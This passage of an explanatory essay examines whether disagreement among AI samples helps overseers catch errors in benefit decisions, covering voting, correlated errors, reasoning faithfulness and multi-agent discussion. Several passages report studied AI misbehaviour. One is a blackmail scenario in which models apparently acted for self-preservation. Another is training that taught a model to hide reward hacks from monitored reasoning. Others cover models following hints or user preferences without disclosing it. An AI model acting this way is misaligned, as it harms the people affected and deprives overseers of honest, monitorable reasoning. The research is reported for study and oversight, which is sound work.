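The counterarguments alone made juniors feel less marginalised and more satisfied, but did not significantly change how safe they felt. With the private channel, all three ratings were significantly worse than without AI. Juniors said in interviews that they had expected the AI to get their views heard and felt intimidated when it did not. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Lee and colleagues conclude that interventions can worsen the minority's experience when the group ignores them. They suggest requiring each member to reply briefly to the AI's objection,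 or update a rating, before the group votes.

Only 12 juniors used each version, and the researchers did not vary whether the seniors ignored the model, so this explanation depends largely on the interviews. Seniors could also ignore the counterarguments the model generated itself, but the juniors in those groups felt better than they did without AI. The harm seems to come from watching others ignore one's own opinion. This is almost the reverse of Nemeth's experiment, because the junior's disagreement was authentic but the seniors took it for a machine's routine objection. A claimant could suffer the same loss if her argument reached the caseworker only as part of an AI-written counter-case.

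Neither version gave juniors much influence over the result. Final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time. Neither task had a correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether more dissent would have improved the decisions. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), an earlier paper about such a system, one junior thought that if the outcome would be the same, it was better to save the energy and decide without AI. The paper also hypothesizes that moderate challenge helps a group, while too much overloads it and makes members less willing to use the system.

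### What the existence of an objection can tell an overseer

An office can commission an argument against any verdict, so finding such an argument in the file is not evidence of a mistake. An unprompted dissent can be evidence of a mistake if such dissents are more common when the verdict is wrong.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the benefits office refuses 1,000 claims and 100 of the refusals are mistakes. If it commissions a counter-case for every file, a file with a counter-case still has a 10% chance of being a mistake. Now suppose that unprompted dissent appears in 60 of the 100 wrong refusals and 180 of the 900 correct ones. Of the 240 files with a dissent, 25% are mistakes, compared with about 5% of the other 760. A caseworker who rechecked those 240 files would find 60 mistakes, compared with about 24 in a random selection of the same size. This advantage depends on how much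 more common dissent is in wrong refusals than in correct ones. If it were equally common in both, choosing files by dissent would be no better than choosing them at random.

The content of a commissioned counter-case can still be useful. If a model asked to argue for granting can find only trivial points, that is some reassurance about the refusal, though a fluent model may make a weak case look strong. In the invented example, 40 wrong refusals have no dissent, so a commissioned objection may be the only one the caseworker sees for those files.

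An office could therefore use unprompted dissent to decide which files need a second look, and request an argument against the verdict when every run agrees but a mistake would be serious. It should label the two kinds of dissent differently. A caseworker who mistakes a requested argument for real disagreement may give it more thought, but she will also think the verdict is less certain than the evidence shows.

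## What does disagreement among samples reveal about errors?

Researchers have asked a model the same questions many times and compared its votes with the known answers to see whether unprompted dissent is more common when the verdict is wrong. Most of the questions come from maths, science and finance exams, so the results are only a rough guide to benefit claims.

### Why voting helps

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method in three steps. They gave a model a few worked solutions followed by a new question, so that it would write out its reasoning before answering. They then drew up to 40 samples, with enough randomness for the reasoning to vary. Finally, they took the most frequent answer. If m samples end in the answers a₁ to aₘ, the verdict is:

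verdict = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

The term 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if sample i gave the answer a and 0 otherwise. The sum is therefore the number of votes for a, and "argmax" picks the answer with the most votes. The formula does not use the samples' reasoning, so a badly argued sample counts as much as a well argued one.

The gains from voting were large for the models of the time. On a set of school maths problems, Google's PaLM model got 56.5% right when it gave one answer, choosing the most probable continuation at each step, and 74.4% right with a vote among 40 samples.

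Wang and colleagues' explanation is that different sound arguments lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. Suppose an arbitration service asks a model 20 times how much a builder owes. Eight samples give £40,000, and the other 12 each give a different sum. If £40,000 is correct, it wins with only 40% of the votes. Voting can therefore help even a model that is usually wrong. The accuracy of LaMDA, an older Google model, rose from 17.1% to 27.7% on the same maths problems.

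A benefit claim has only two possible answers, so all the wrong samples give the same verdict. Majority voting therefore helps only on claims where the model is right more than half the time. If each sample has a 70% chance of being right, a majority of 20 samples is right about 95% of the time. If each has a 30% chance, the majority is right less than 2% of the time, and the claimant would be much better off with a single sample.

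### When the most common answer is wrong

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how often voting across samples lowers accuracy on hard questions. The study tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Bahuguna drew at least 64 samples per question and compared the accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of a single sample. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

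Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting helped a lot on a smaller number of questions. Accuracy fell by 47 percentage points on the worst-affected question and rose by as much as 66 or 70 on a few others. An office that looked only at the average would not notice that voting had made the outcome worse for most files. But these models are weak, the wrong options are designed to be tempting, and Llama was barely better than guessing. With a stronger model, voting should reduce accuracy on far fewer questions.

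Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that this makes them more accurate but also makes their mistakes more alike. The main comparison used two sizes of Qwen3, a model that can run with its reasoning mode on or off. Only that setting changes, so any difference comes from the reasoning. Althoubi drew eight samples for each of 1,171 maths, science and general-knowledge problems, and included other models as a check, for a total of 74,944 samples.

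For each problem, Althoubi calculated the probability that two wrong samples picked at random give the same answer. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, that probability is:

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1)

If six samples get the builder's debt wrong, four giving one sum and two another, C is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or about 0.47. Turning reasoning on raised C in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five sets of problems), typically by about 0.13. Because the reasoning mode got fewer problems wrong, Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes made at least two errors. C rose again in all nine comparisons that had enough problems left.

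Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. The two effects roughly cancel out, so voting helps about as much as it does without reasoning. A reasoning model makes fewer mistakes, but voting is less likely to correct the ones it does make. This matters most for disputes over sums or dates, because wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same.

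### How much confidence a vote of 14 to 6 supports

In the disability claim, 14 samples refuse the benefit and six grant it. Suppose that each sample has a 70% chance of being right on any claim, and that before the vote the office considers refusal and approval equally likely to be correct. Each sample that refuses multiplies the odds in favour of refusal by 0.7/0.3, and each sample that grants divides them by the same amount. The final odds would be (0.7/0.3)⁸, or about 879 to 1, which is a probability of about 99.9% that refusal is correct.

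*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the general formula for how likely a majority is to be right. If each sample is right with probability p and wrong with probability q, a majority that wins by d votes is right with probability 1/(1 + (q/p)ᵈ). Only the margin matters, so a 14 to 6 majority is as likely to be right as an 8 to 0 majority. With p at 0.7, an 8 to 6 majority is only 84.5% likely to be right.

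The weak point is the assumption that samples are right 70% of the time on every claim. Suppose instead that this is true of 80% of claims, and that samples are right only 30% of the time on the other 20%. Perhaps those claims depend on a word in the rule, such as "reliably", that the model tends to overlook. A 14-to-6 vote for refusal could then easily come from either an ordinary claim that the office should refuse or a tricky one that it should grant. That split is equally likely in both cases, so the office can't tell from the vote which it has. It knows only that ordinary claims are four times as common, so its confidence in the refusal falls to about 80%.

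More samples would hardly help. If the office drew 200 samples and they split 140 to 60, the first calculation would make refusal almost certain, while the second would still give 80%. Sasahara and colleagues call a split "side-blind" because it shows that the samples disagree but not which side is right. To do better, the office needs evidence from outside the vote, such as the system's accuracy on past claims with known correct outcomes.

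### Disagreement as a warning

In that example, even a vote of 20 to 0 would leave the office only 80% confident, because samples lean equally strongly in both kinds of claim. Real caseloads also include easy files on which nearly every sample is right, so agreement is more reassuring than in the example, and disagreement is a stronger sign of error.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured the difference with two commercial models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They took 200 questions from each of four sets of finance questions and altered them in up to ten ways, such as rewording them, translating them or changing the order of the options. They scored how consistently the model answered each question across its original and altered versions. This differs slightly from running an identical file 20 times, because the input changes too. In the table,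 each question counts once for every type of alteration and model set-up, and a score of at least 0.8 out of 1 counts as consistent.

| Answers | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

An inconsistent answer was nearly six times as likely to be wrong as a consistent one. Inconsistent answers made up about 10% of the total but contained 40% of the errors, so a reviewer who could check only one answer in ten would find about four times as many errors by checking the inconsistent ones as by choosing at random. But two thirds of the inconsistent answers were right, so inconsistency is a reason to recheck a verdict but not to reverse it.

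Disagreement may be a much weaker warning of error in other models. In Bahuguna's experiment, Qwen's most common answer was right on 52.5% of questions when at least three quarters of its samples agreed, and on 33.9% when fewer than half did. The corresponding figures for Llama were 28.6% and 30.4%, so agreement among its samples didn't help identify correct answers. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing a small set of questions with known answers before relying on consistency in a new field. A benefits office would need to run such a test on its own claims and repeat it whenever it changed models.

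Two studies found no significant evidence that a sample's confidence helps to tell right answers from wrong ones on the same question. Bahuguna measured the probability the Qwen model gave to its chosen option as it wrote its answer. Samples that disagreed with the most common answer typically favoured their own option over the next best by odds of hundreds of millions to one. They were as confident as the samples they disagreed with, and within a single question the right samples were not detectably more confident than the wrong ones. Althoubi tried giving more weight to confident samples, using seven methods on eight models and five sets of problems. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote.

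### When the losing answer is better

If dissent is a warning, an office might let a strong minority replace the verdict. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, call this an override. An override is a rescue if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and a regression if it does the reverse. With R rescues and D regressions among N cases, accuracy changes by (R − D)/N. Overrides that replace one wrong answer with another do not affect accuracy.

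Overriding the verdict on a yes-or-no claim either corrects an error or creates one. If refusals with a 14-to-6 vote are right 80% of the time, granting 100 such claims would correct 20 errors and create 80. It would therefore be a mistake to reverse these refusals automatically, even though the six dissenting samples justify a second look.

When more than two answers are possible, the right one may not be in the record. Ma and Zhang gave 150 competition maths questions to three openly available reasoning models and took a vote among 16 samples. The vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, at least one of the 16 samples had the right answer in only 43% of cases. In the other 57%, someone who read all the minority reasoning and chose the best answer would still have been wrong.

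The researchers then tested ways of finding a better answer, replacing the voted answer only when enough of eight new attempts agreed on a different one. More reasoning by the same model rarely changed the answer. Even when the original vote was wrong and only five of the eight attempts had to agree, they confirmed the wrong answer 31% of the time and overrode it in fewer than 5% of cases.

Asking the model to write programs that calculate the answer worked better. Requiring at least six of the eight programs to agree produced 2.6 rescues per 100 cases and no regressions. Lowering the threshold to five produced 2.8 rescues but also 0.7 regressions. Using a second, more accurate model produced more rescues, up to nine per 100, but the combination did not reliably beat that model alone. A less accurate second model caused more regressions than rescues at thresholds of five and six.

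These methods look for new answers and don't use the arguments in the losing samples. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a small model to use those arguments. The model read a maths problem with eight attempted solutions, wrote its own final solution, and was rewarded when the answer was right. In many of the training examples the most common answer was wrong, so that the model would learn to recognise a correct minority. The training also included easier examples in which the majority was right, and leaving these out made the results clearly worse.

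On the 2025 edition of AIME, an American maths competition, single solutions were right 35.7% of the time. Voting among eight solutions was right 45.9% of the time, and the trained model, which read all eight, was right 50.0% of the time. At least one of the eight was right 61.4% of the time, so the model still missed many correct answers it had been given. It beat voting by roughly three to five percentage points on all four competitions tested, and its advantage was largest when the most common answer had few votes. In one example, none of the eight solutions was right, and the model combined parts of them into a correct one.

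Without the extra training, the same model did slightly better than voting on two competitions and worse on the other two, so giving a model the minority reasoning and asking for its conclusion is not enough. Zhao and colleagues could train their model because they had about 40,000 maths problems with known answers. A benefits office has few claims whose correct outcome is beyond dispute. Appeal decisions could supply some, but only for people who appealed.

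### Why nine models may be worth two votes

A panel of different models can make up for a single model's blind spots only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. If one model overlooks the word "reliably", another might not.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

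To work out what the nine votes were worth, Kohli first recorded each model's result on each item as 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right. The next step was to calculate how strongly these records were correlated for each of the 36 possible pairs of models. A correlation of 0 means that one model's errors are no guide to the other's, and 1 means that they always err together. The average was 0.391. For k models with an average correlation of φ, the effective number of votes is:

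k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

At a correlation of 0.391, nine models are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent models, so the average of their results is about as uncertain as the average of two independent ones. Adding models barely helps, because the equivalent number cannot exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6, at this correlation. A panel of three, the size of Perplexity's Model Council, would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent models if its models had the same correlation.

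The panel got 72.0% of the items right, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Kohli estimated that nine models with the same individual error patterns but independent mistakes would have reached about 94%. In two similar tests, the best single model clearly beat the panel. However, an office can identify its best model only if it has cases with known answers.

Errors were only slightly less correlated between models from different companies than between models from the same company, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in their finance questions. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 of the 4,264 items they had in common, about 3.5 times the number expected if their errors were independent.

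The formula also applies to repeated samples from one model. Samples drawn on the same file don't affect one another, but across many files they tend to be right or wrong together because they share the model's strengths and weaknesses. In the invented office where 20% of claims are tricky, the correlation is about 0.11. The office's 20 samples are therefore worth about 6.5 independent votes, and no number of samples would be worth more than about nine.

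Disagreement among the nine models in Kohli's panel was still a useful warning of error. The panel was right on 90.9% of the items on which all nine agreed, and on 63.1% of the rest. Some of the items that divided the panel may have been ambiguous rather than difficult, since the human annotators often disagreed as well.

### Why unanimity is not an all-clear

When the nine models agreed unanimously, they were wrong about 9% of the time, whereas they would almost never have been wrong if their mistakes had been independent. Similarly, 60% of all errors on the finance questions were among the consistent answers. In more than three quarters of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every altered version of the question. More samples would be unlikely to expose these errors, and raising the required agreement from 0.8 to 1 would remove very few of them.

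Even a modest correlation between errors makes it much more common for everyone to be wrong together. Sasahara and colleagues simulated panels of 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. With independent errors, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.2 in the simulation's underlying scores, all 14 were wrong about once in 2,000 questions, and with 0.5, about once in 66.

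Samples can also agree because they all read the same faulty evidence. *FinVeriQA* (2026) tested an AI system that answers financial questions from retrieved documents, drawing five samples per question. When the researchers corrupted all the evidence, accuracy fell from 50% to zero, but agreement among the samples hardly changed, from 0.55 to 0.59. If the assessor in the disability claim had written up the wrong person's walking test, all 20 samples would read that report and might well refuse the claim unanimously.

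The six samples in favour of the claimant therefore give a caseworker good reason to recheck the refusal, although on the votes alone it is still more likely to be right than wrong. Their argument could change the verdict. The caseworker can check whether the word "reliably" appears in the rule and whether the samples describe the physiotherapist's letter accurately, and neither check depends on how many samples made the point. A losing sample may also be useless as both an answer and a warning, for example if it misread the letter and the refusal is correct.

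When all the samples agree, the caseworker has no dissent to start from, but the samples may share the same mistake. An office that rechecks only split votes will never find these mistakes or learn how common they are. It also needs people to decide a random selection of the unanimous files from scratch, using the original evidence where possible.

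## Does the written dissent reflect what divided the system?

All six samples that grant the disability claim rely on the physiotherapist's letter in their written reasoning, but the letter may not be what divided the system. A sample's reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer. A model that summarises the samples may soften or rewrite the dissent. In a system of several models that discuss the case, usually called agents, the discussion may remove the dissent before it is recorded.

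### Planting a hint

Researchers can't look up why a model gave an answer, so they test whether its written reasoning is faithful by supplying a reason themselves. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning would mention the hint.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 openly available reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. One hint stated that a Stanford professor favoured the wrong answer. Another told the model that it had chosen that answer itself in an earlier conversation, and a third claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key. The models ran with randomness turned down to zero, so chance should explain few of the switches. The measure is:

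faithfulness rate = switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

The models switched answers 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of those cases, or 69.7%. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It also depended on the hint. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor 53.9%, and their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5%. The last figure is the most worrying for a benefits office, because a file that comes back for reconsideration usually contains the earlier decision.

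These percentages depend heavily on how acknowledgements are judged. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for set phrases gave 74.4%, the same search backed by a panel of three models gave 82.6%, and a single stricter model gave the 69.7% above. The methods differed most on the professor hint, where the panel method gave 97.3% and the stricter model 53.9%. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor but often, according to the stricter model, did not treat the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. This is one reason results from different studies are hard to compare. In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, using more explicit hints and a different standard.

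Where a model meets an influence also matters. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 openly available models questions of opinion, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, together with signs of the user's views. The signs were either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browser history, and they appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, which is software that fetches documents for the model. The researchers counted only cases in which the same model took no firm position without these signs. Among answers that suited the user, they measured how often the reasoning recorded a decision to do so.

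All 15 models recorded that decision less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw material. They also recorded it less often when the views came through a tool rather than in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. The researchers also measured how often, among all cases with signs of the user's views, the answer suited the user and the reasoning did not record the decision. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between message and tool on this second measure by at most 7 points. A benefits system typically receives its evidence as raw documents and may use tools to fetch them. If an email in the file showed that a manager wanted fewer approvals, a sample that followed the manager's preference might well not mention doing so. But the study used questions of opinion, and models may treat evidence about a claim differently.

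### Rerunning from a chosen step

Hints reveal influences that the reasoning leaves out. Researchers test whether a stated reason made a difference by rerunning the model from that point. The benefits office could take one of the six samples, keep the text through the sentence about reliable walking, and have the model write the rest 100 times. It would then delete that sentence and have the model continue from there another 100 times. If the model granted the benefit 80 times with the sentence and 35 times without it, the sentence affected the decision. If the counts were 80 and 78, the sentence had little effect. *Thought Anchors* (2025) used this kind of resampling to measure how much each sentence affects the final answer.

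One difficulty is that the model may make the deleted point again a few lines later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore kept resampling until the point stayed out of the rest of the text. They then compared the outcomes using a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

importance = Σₐ p(a) log(p(a) / q(a))

Here q(a) is the probability of outcome a when the sentence is present, and p(a) is the probability when the point is absent throughout. The result is zero if removing the point does not change these probabilities. In the benefit claim, a fall in approvals from 80% to 35% gives about 0.48, and a fall from 80% to 78% gives about 0.001.

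The researchers applied this method to an invented scenario in which models blackmail a man over an affair, apparently to protect themselves. They took 20 samples that ended in blackmail from each of four models and generated 100 continuations for each sentence. Some samples contained what looks like a confession of motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These statements disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the threat had a larger effect. A motive found by reading the samples would therefore have explained almost nothing about the decision.

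*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) describes a simpler test for calculations. The researchers slightly change a number in one step and make the model answer immediately. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't use that step. The test would work better for a dispute over how much a builder owes than for one over the word "reliably".

An office can run these tests only if it has stored the full reasoning and can still use the same version of the model. The tests take too much work to run on every file, but an auditor could run them on a small selection.

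### Different reasons by chance

A reason can have a real effect within one sample and still not explain why the samples disagree. Macar and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, whether to interview applicants for an IT job. They chose eight prompts on which its answers varied, and on average it answered yes 46.3% of the time. For each prompt, they generated 500 samples and reran the model once from every sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and calculated the average effect of each group:

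effect = p(yes, given the text up to and including the sentence) − p(yes, given only the text before it)

Sentences that described the applicant as overqualified, for instance because a previous job was more senior, pushed the model strongly towards answering no. The CV was the same in every sample, so the model could have made this point every time, but whether it did depended partly on the random draws earlier in the sample.

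The benefit claim could work in the same way. Suppose that 12 of the 20 samples mention that the claimant has to lie down for hours after a walk. Six of those 12 grant the benefit and six refuse it, while the other eight samples all refuse. The point did help the claimant, since the approval rate is 50% among samples that mention it and 30% overall. All six minority samples mention it, but so do six of the 14 refusals. Someone who read only the minority samples would think that the majority had overlooked the letter, when nearly half of them had considered it and refused anyway. If every sample treats the point as evenly balanced, there is no lasting difference between the six that granted and the six that refused.

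The office can find this out only if it also stores the majority's reasoning. A point that appears on only one side is more likely to be what divided the samples, though this is not certain. A more reliable method is to draw new samples and check whether the same point appears with the same answer again.

### When training acts on what a model writes

Training can make a model's written reasoning less faithful. In one common form of training, software scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Models sometimes learn shortcuts, known as reward hacks, that earn a high score without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning.

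During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. Google also examined the solutions, so it could see that this was wrong.

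In a comparable run, after Google stopped the training process from seeing the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning, rather than training in general, caused the silence. However, the run with the pressure was small and not part of any production model, so the figures do not describe how Gemini 4 Argon behaves.

Rewarding tidy or unanimous records could teach a decision system to stop writing down its doubts, though this is an inference, not a finding of Google's. Suppose a supplier trains the benefits model with a score that falls whenever a sample raises an objection that takes up a caseworker's time. The model could improve its score by raising fewer bad objections, or by making the same doubtful refusals and leaving out the doubts. The record would look cleaner either way. A model might not learn to hide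 doubts as readily as shortcuts, but an office that wants useful dissent still has good reason to keep the content of the reasoning out of the training score, and to check verdicts against claims with known outcomes whenever dissent becomes rarer.

The problem may grow as models improve. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well OpenAI's models work without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write in it. These are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the results indicate that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

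### What a summary can leave out

Few caseworkers will read 20 complete samples, so an office may want a model to condense them. A summary can include the dissent and still weaken it. One of the six samples might argue that the rule requires reliable walking and that, according to the letter, the claimant cannot repeat the walk that day. A summary might turn this into "some uncertainty remains about the claimant's stamina". The caseworker would not learn that the doubt concerned the legal test, or which document to check.

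It is unclear how often models do this when they merge conflicting answers. The closest evidence comes from a different task, in which a model reasons and then writes a final answer. Young searched both the reasoning and the answers for words showing awareness of a planted hint. On average, the reasoning contained such words in about 87.5% of cases, and the final answer in about 28.6%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 93.0% of cases but never in its final answers. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 95.5% for reasoning and 72.5% for final answers.

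Searching for words is a crude measure, and a final answer does not have to repeat everything in the reasoning. Models may also have learned not to mention a hint about an answer key to users, a reason that would not apply to a physiotherapist's letter. Still, the gap appeared in all 12 models, so an office that stored only the final answers might lose much of what influenced them, even before another model summarised anything.

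To measure how much the summaries lose, the office could take 100 files with a split vote, have a person write down the minority's main point in each, and count how many summaries state it as strongly as the original did. If 70 do, a caseworker who relied on the summaries would miss or misjudge the dissent in the other 30. If the office also kept the original samples and linked each summarised point to the passage it came from, the caseworker or a tribunal could check the wording.

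### What discussion does to dissent

Some systems have agents answer separately and then discuss the case. In *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law*, Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień (2026) tested one such system, built from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, on yes-or-no questions. Three agents each gave an answer, then read the other two agents' responses and revised their own in each of two further rounds. A majority vote then decided the verdict.

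Overall, the system did about as well as a single run of the same model, but it got different questions right. On 250 questions about privacy policies, three agents that voted without discussion differed from the single run on eight. Three agents that discussed for two rounds differed on 15 and were right on 11 of those. The numbers are small and some of the differences will be random, but discussion may be changing some answers.

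In one case, the agents had to decide whether a policy that covered location data also covered location data from wifi. They first gave conflicting responses, some of which brought in irrelevant material about phone numbers, and then reached the correct answer. A record of only the final vote would omit the conflict and the irrelevant material. If the same thing happened in a benefit claim, a reviewer with only that record could not tell that the agents had disagreed.

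Discussion may not always produce agreement. *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) recreated the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror persuades the other 11 to acquit a young man accused of killing his father. Twelve agents each received the full case file and a description of one juror, including his biases, speaking style and main arguments. They voted every 12 turns, and the discussion ended when they were unanimous or when three votes in a row brought no change. Ersoz tested two older models, GPT-4o and Llama-4-Scout, in three versions. In the first, 11 jurors began with an assigned vote of guilty and one with not guilty. The second left out the assigned votes, and the third kept them but told the jurors to be open-minded. Each model played each version three times.

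Of the 18 runs, 17 ended without a unanimous verdict, and the other ended in an acquittal by Llama jurors who had no assigned votes. GPT-4o's jurors changed about one vote per run in every version. Llama's jurors changed two votes per run in the basic version and six when told to be open-minded. In every run, the agent that played the film's dissenter kept arguing for reasonable doubt.

Discussion did not erase the dissent here, but the agents were playing parts. An agent told to act as a stubborn juror may hold out because of the script, whereas Steging's three agents had no assigned characters and were directly asked to revise their answers. Three runs of each version are also too few to measure a rate. Ersoz suggests that GPT-4o is more rigid because its maker trained it more intensively on human feedback, but the two models differ in many other ways. Neither study estimates how often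 discussion removes dissent in a working decision system.

The office can avoid depending on that estimate by storing each agent's answer and reasoning before that agent sees the others'. Suppose two agents refuse the disability claim and the third grants it, then changes its vote after reading the other two responses. The final vote is three to nothing, the same as if all three had refused from the start. But the third agent's new vote is not a separate judgment, and its first may have been right. The first votes are better evidence of how doubtful the claim is, although even they may share the same mistake.

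Storing both rounds also lets a reviewer see why the vote changed. The third agent might have changed its vote because another agent pointed out that it had misread the date on the physiotherapist's letter, which would be a good reason. Or it might have adopted the majority's answer without addressing the point about reliable walking. Storing both rounds takes few extra resources, since the system has to generate the first answers anyway.

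### Whether a good argument needs to be faithful

A sound argument in a dissent is useful even if it doesn't reflect what divided the system. Lawyers can use the reasoning in a judge's dissent even if the judge had private motives for writing it. Similarly, if the point about reliable walking is right, the office should grant the benefit, whatever led the model to write it. For this purpose, an unfaithful dissent is as useful as a commissioned counter-case, which nobody takes as an explanation of why the system reached its verdict.

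The reply is correct about the single claim, provided the reader checks the argument against the documents and not just for whether it sounds reasonable. Macar and colleagues collected 40 samples in which a hint had led a model to a wrong answer without appearing in the reasoning. They copied the opening sentences of each sample's reasoning into a prompt without the hint and had the same model continue 100 times. The more text they copied, the more often the model reached the wrong answer, usually with no single sentence responsible for the change. The bias was spread thinly over many plausible steps, which the model did not immediately reject even without the hint, and a caseworker could be misled just as easily.

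Unfaithful reasoning is much less useful to an auditor who wants to know how the system decides. A 14-to-6 split can still warn of error, whatever the samples wrote. But hundreds of dissents mentioning reliable walking would not prove that the model finds this part of the rule difficult. The real influence may be something that no sample mentions. In research on CV screening, a model's decisions sometimes vary with an applicant's apparent ethnicity or gender, and Macar and colleagues note that the reasoning almost never mentions either. Every argument in such a record could be sound, even if the applicant's name affected which arguments the model produced. To detect that, the auditor would have to change the name, run the otherwise identical file many times, and compare the verdicts.

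## Do overseers judge better when they see the contrary case?

A caseworker who reads the argument about reliable walking before she signs the refusal may catch a mistake or come to doubt a correct decision. Researchers have studied this trade-off between overreliance and underreliance with questions whose answers they know, so they can count both kinds of mistake.

### An opposing explanation from a second model

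Reingold, Shen and Talati (2024), in *Dissenting Explanations*, asked 178 people to decide whether each of 20 reviews of Chicago hotels was genuine. Some came from TripAdvisor, and paid writers who had seen only the hotel's name and website invented the others. Everyone saw the same verdict on each review from one AI model, along with a warning that the AI was not always correct.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups of about 45. The first group saw only the verdict. The second also saw the review with the words that had counted most towards the verdict highlighted. The third saw all of this and was also told that another model had reached the opposite conclusion, with the words that had counted most towards that conclusion highlighted too. The fourth saw highlights for both conclusions, but all of them came from the first model.

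The model was wrong on eight of the 20 reviews, and the study measured overreliance as the share of those eight on which a participant agreed with it. Participants who saw the second model's opposing explanation agreed with wrong verdicts significantly less often than those who saw only the supporting one. They also agreed with them less often than the fourth group did. It therefore seems to matter that another model reached the opposite conclusion, since the effect does not come merely from having more to read or from seeing evidence on both sides.

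Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Reingold and colleagues take this as a good sign, because accuracy would have dropped if people had only become more suspicious of correct verdicts. But it also means that the gain on wrong verdicts came at a price. Let a be the share of the 12 right verdicts that a participant accepts, and w the share of the eight wrong ones. Then:

accuracy = (12a + 8(1 − w)) / 20

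If w falls and accuracy stays the same, a must fall by two thirds as much. Suppose w falls from 60% to 45% (invented figures). The participant then corrects 1.2 more wrong verdicts on average. For accuracy to stay level, she must also reject 1.2 more right ones, which lowers a by 10 percentage points. The real gains and losses may not have balanced exactly, since groups of 45 are too small to reveal a change of a few points in accuracy. But the result gives no sign that people became better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

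A later test by the same researchers supports the same conclusion. They gave the 20 reviews to 45 people without any AI, who got 61% right, about the same as every group that had the model's help. They also measured how closely people's answers agreed with the model's, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when answers match only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always match. Kappa was about 0.12 for people without AI and 0.34 for those who saw a verdict with one explanation. For those who also saw the dissent, it was roughly the same as for people without AI.

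The opposing explanation therefore nearly cancelled the model's influence, both when the model was right and when it was wrong. That did no harm here, because the model was right on 60% of these reviews and people were right on 61% without it. If the model had been much more accurate than the people, cancelling its influence would have made their decisions worse.

The model did so badly because of how the researchers chose the reviews. It was right on 87% of reviews overall, the second model was right on 79%, and the two disagreed on only one in ten. The researchers took all 20 reviews from those disagreements, choosing similar numbers of right and wrong verdicts. The experiment is therefore a fair guide to the effect of showing a dissent when models disagree, but it does not test attaching one to every file, including the easy ones. The explanations were also only highlighted words, which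 give a reader much less to check than an argument about a physiotherapist's letter.

### Arguments for both answers from a better model

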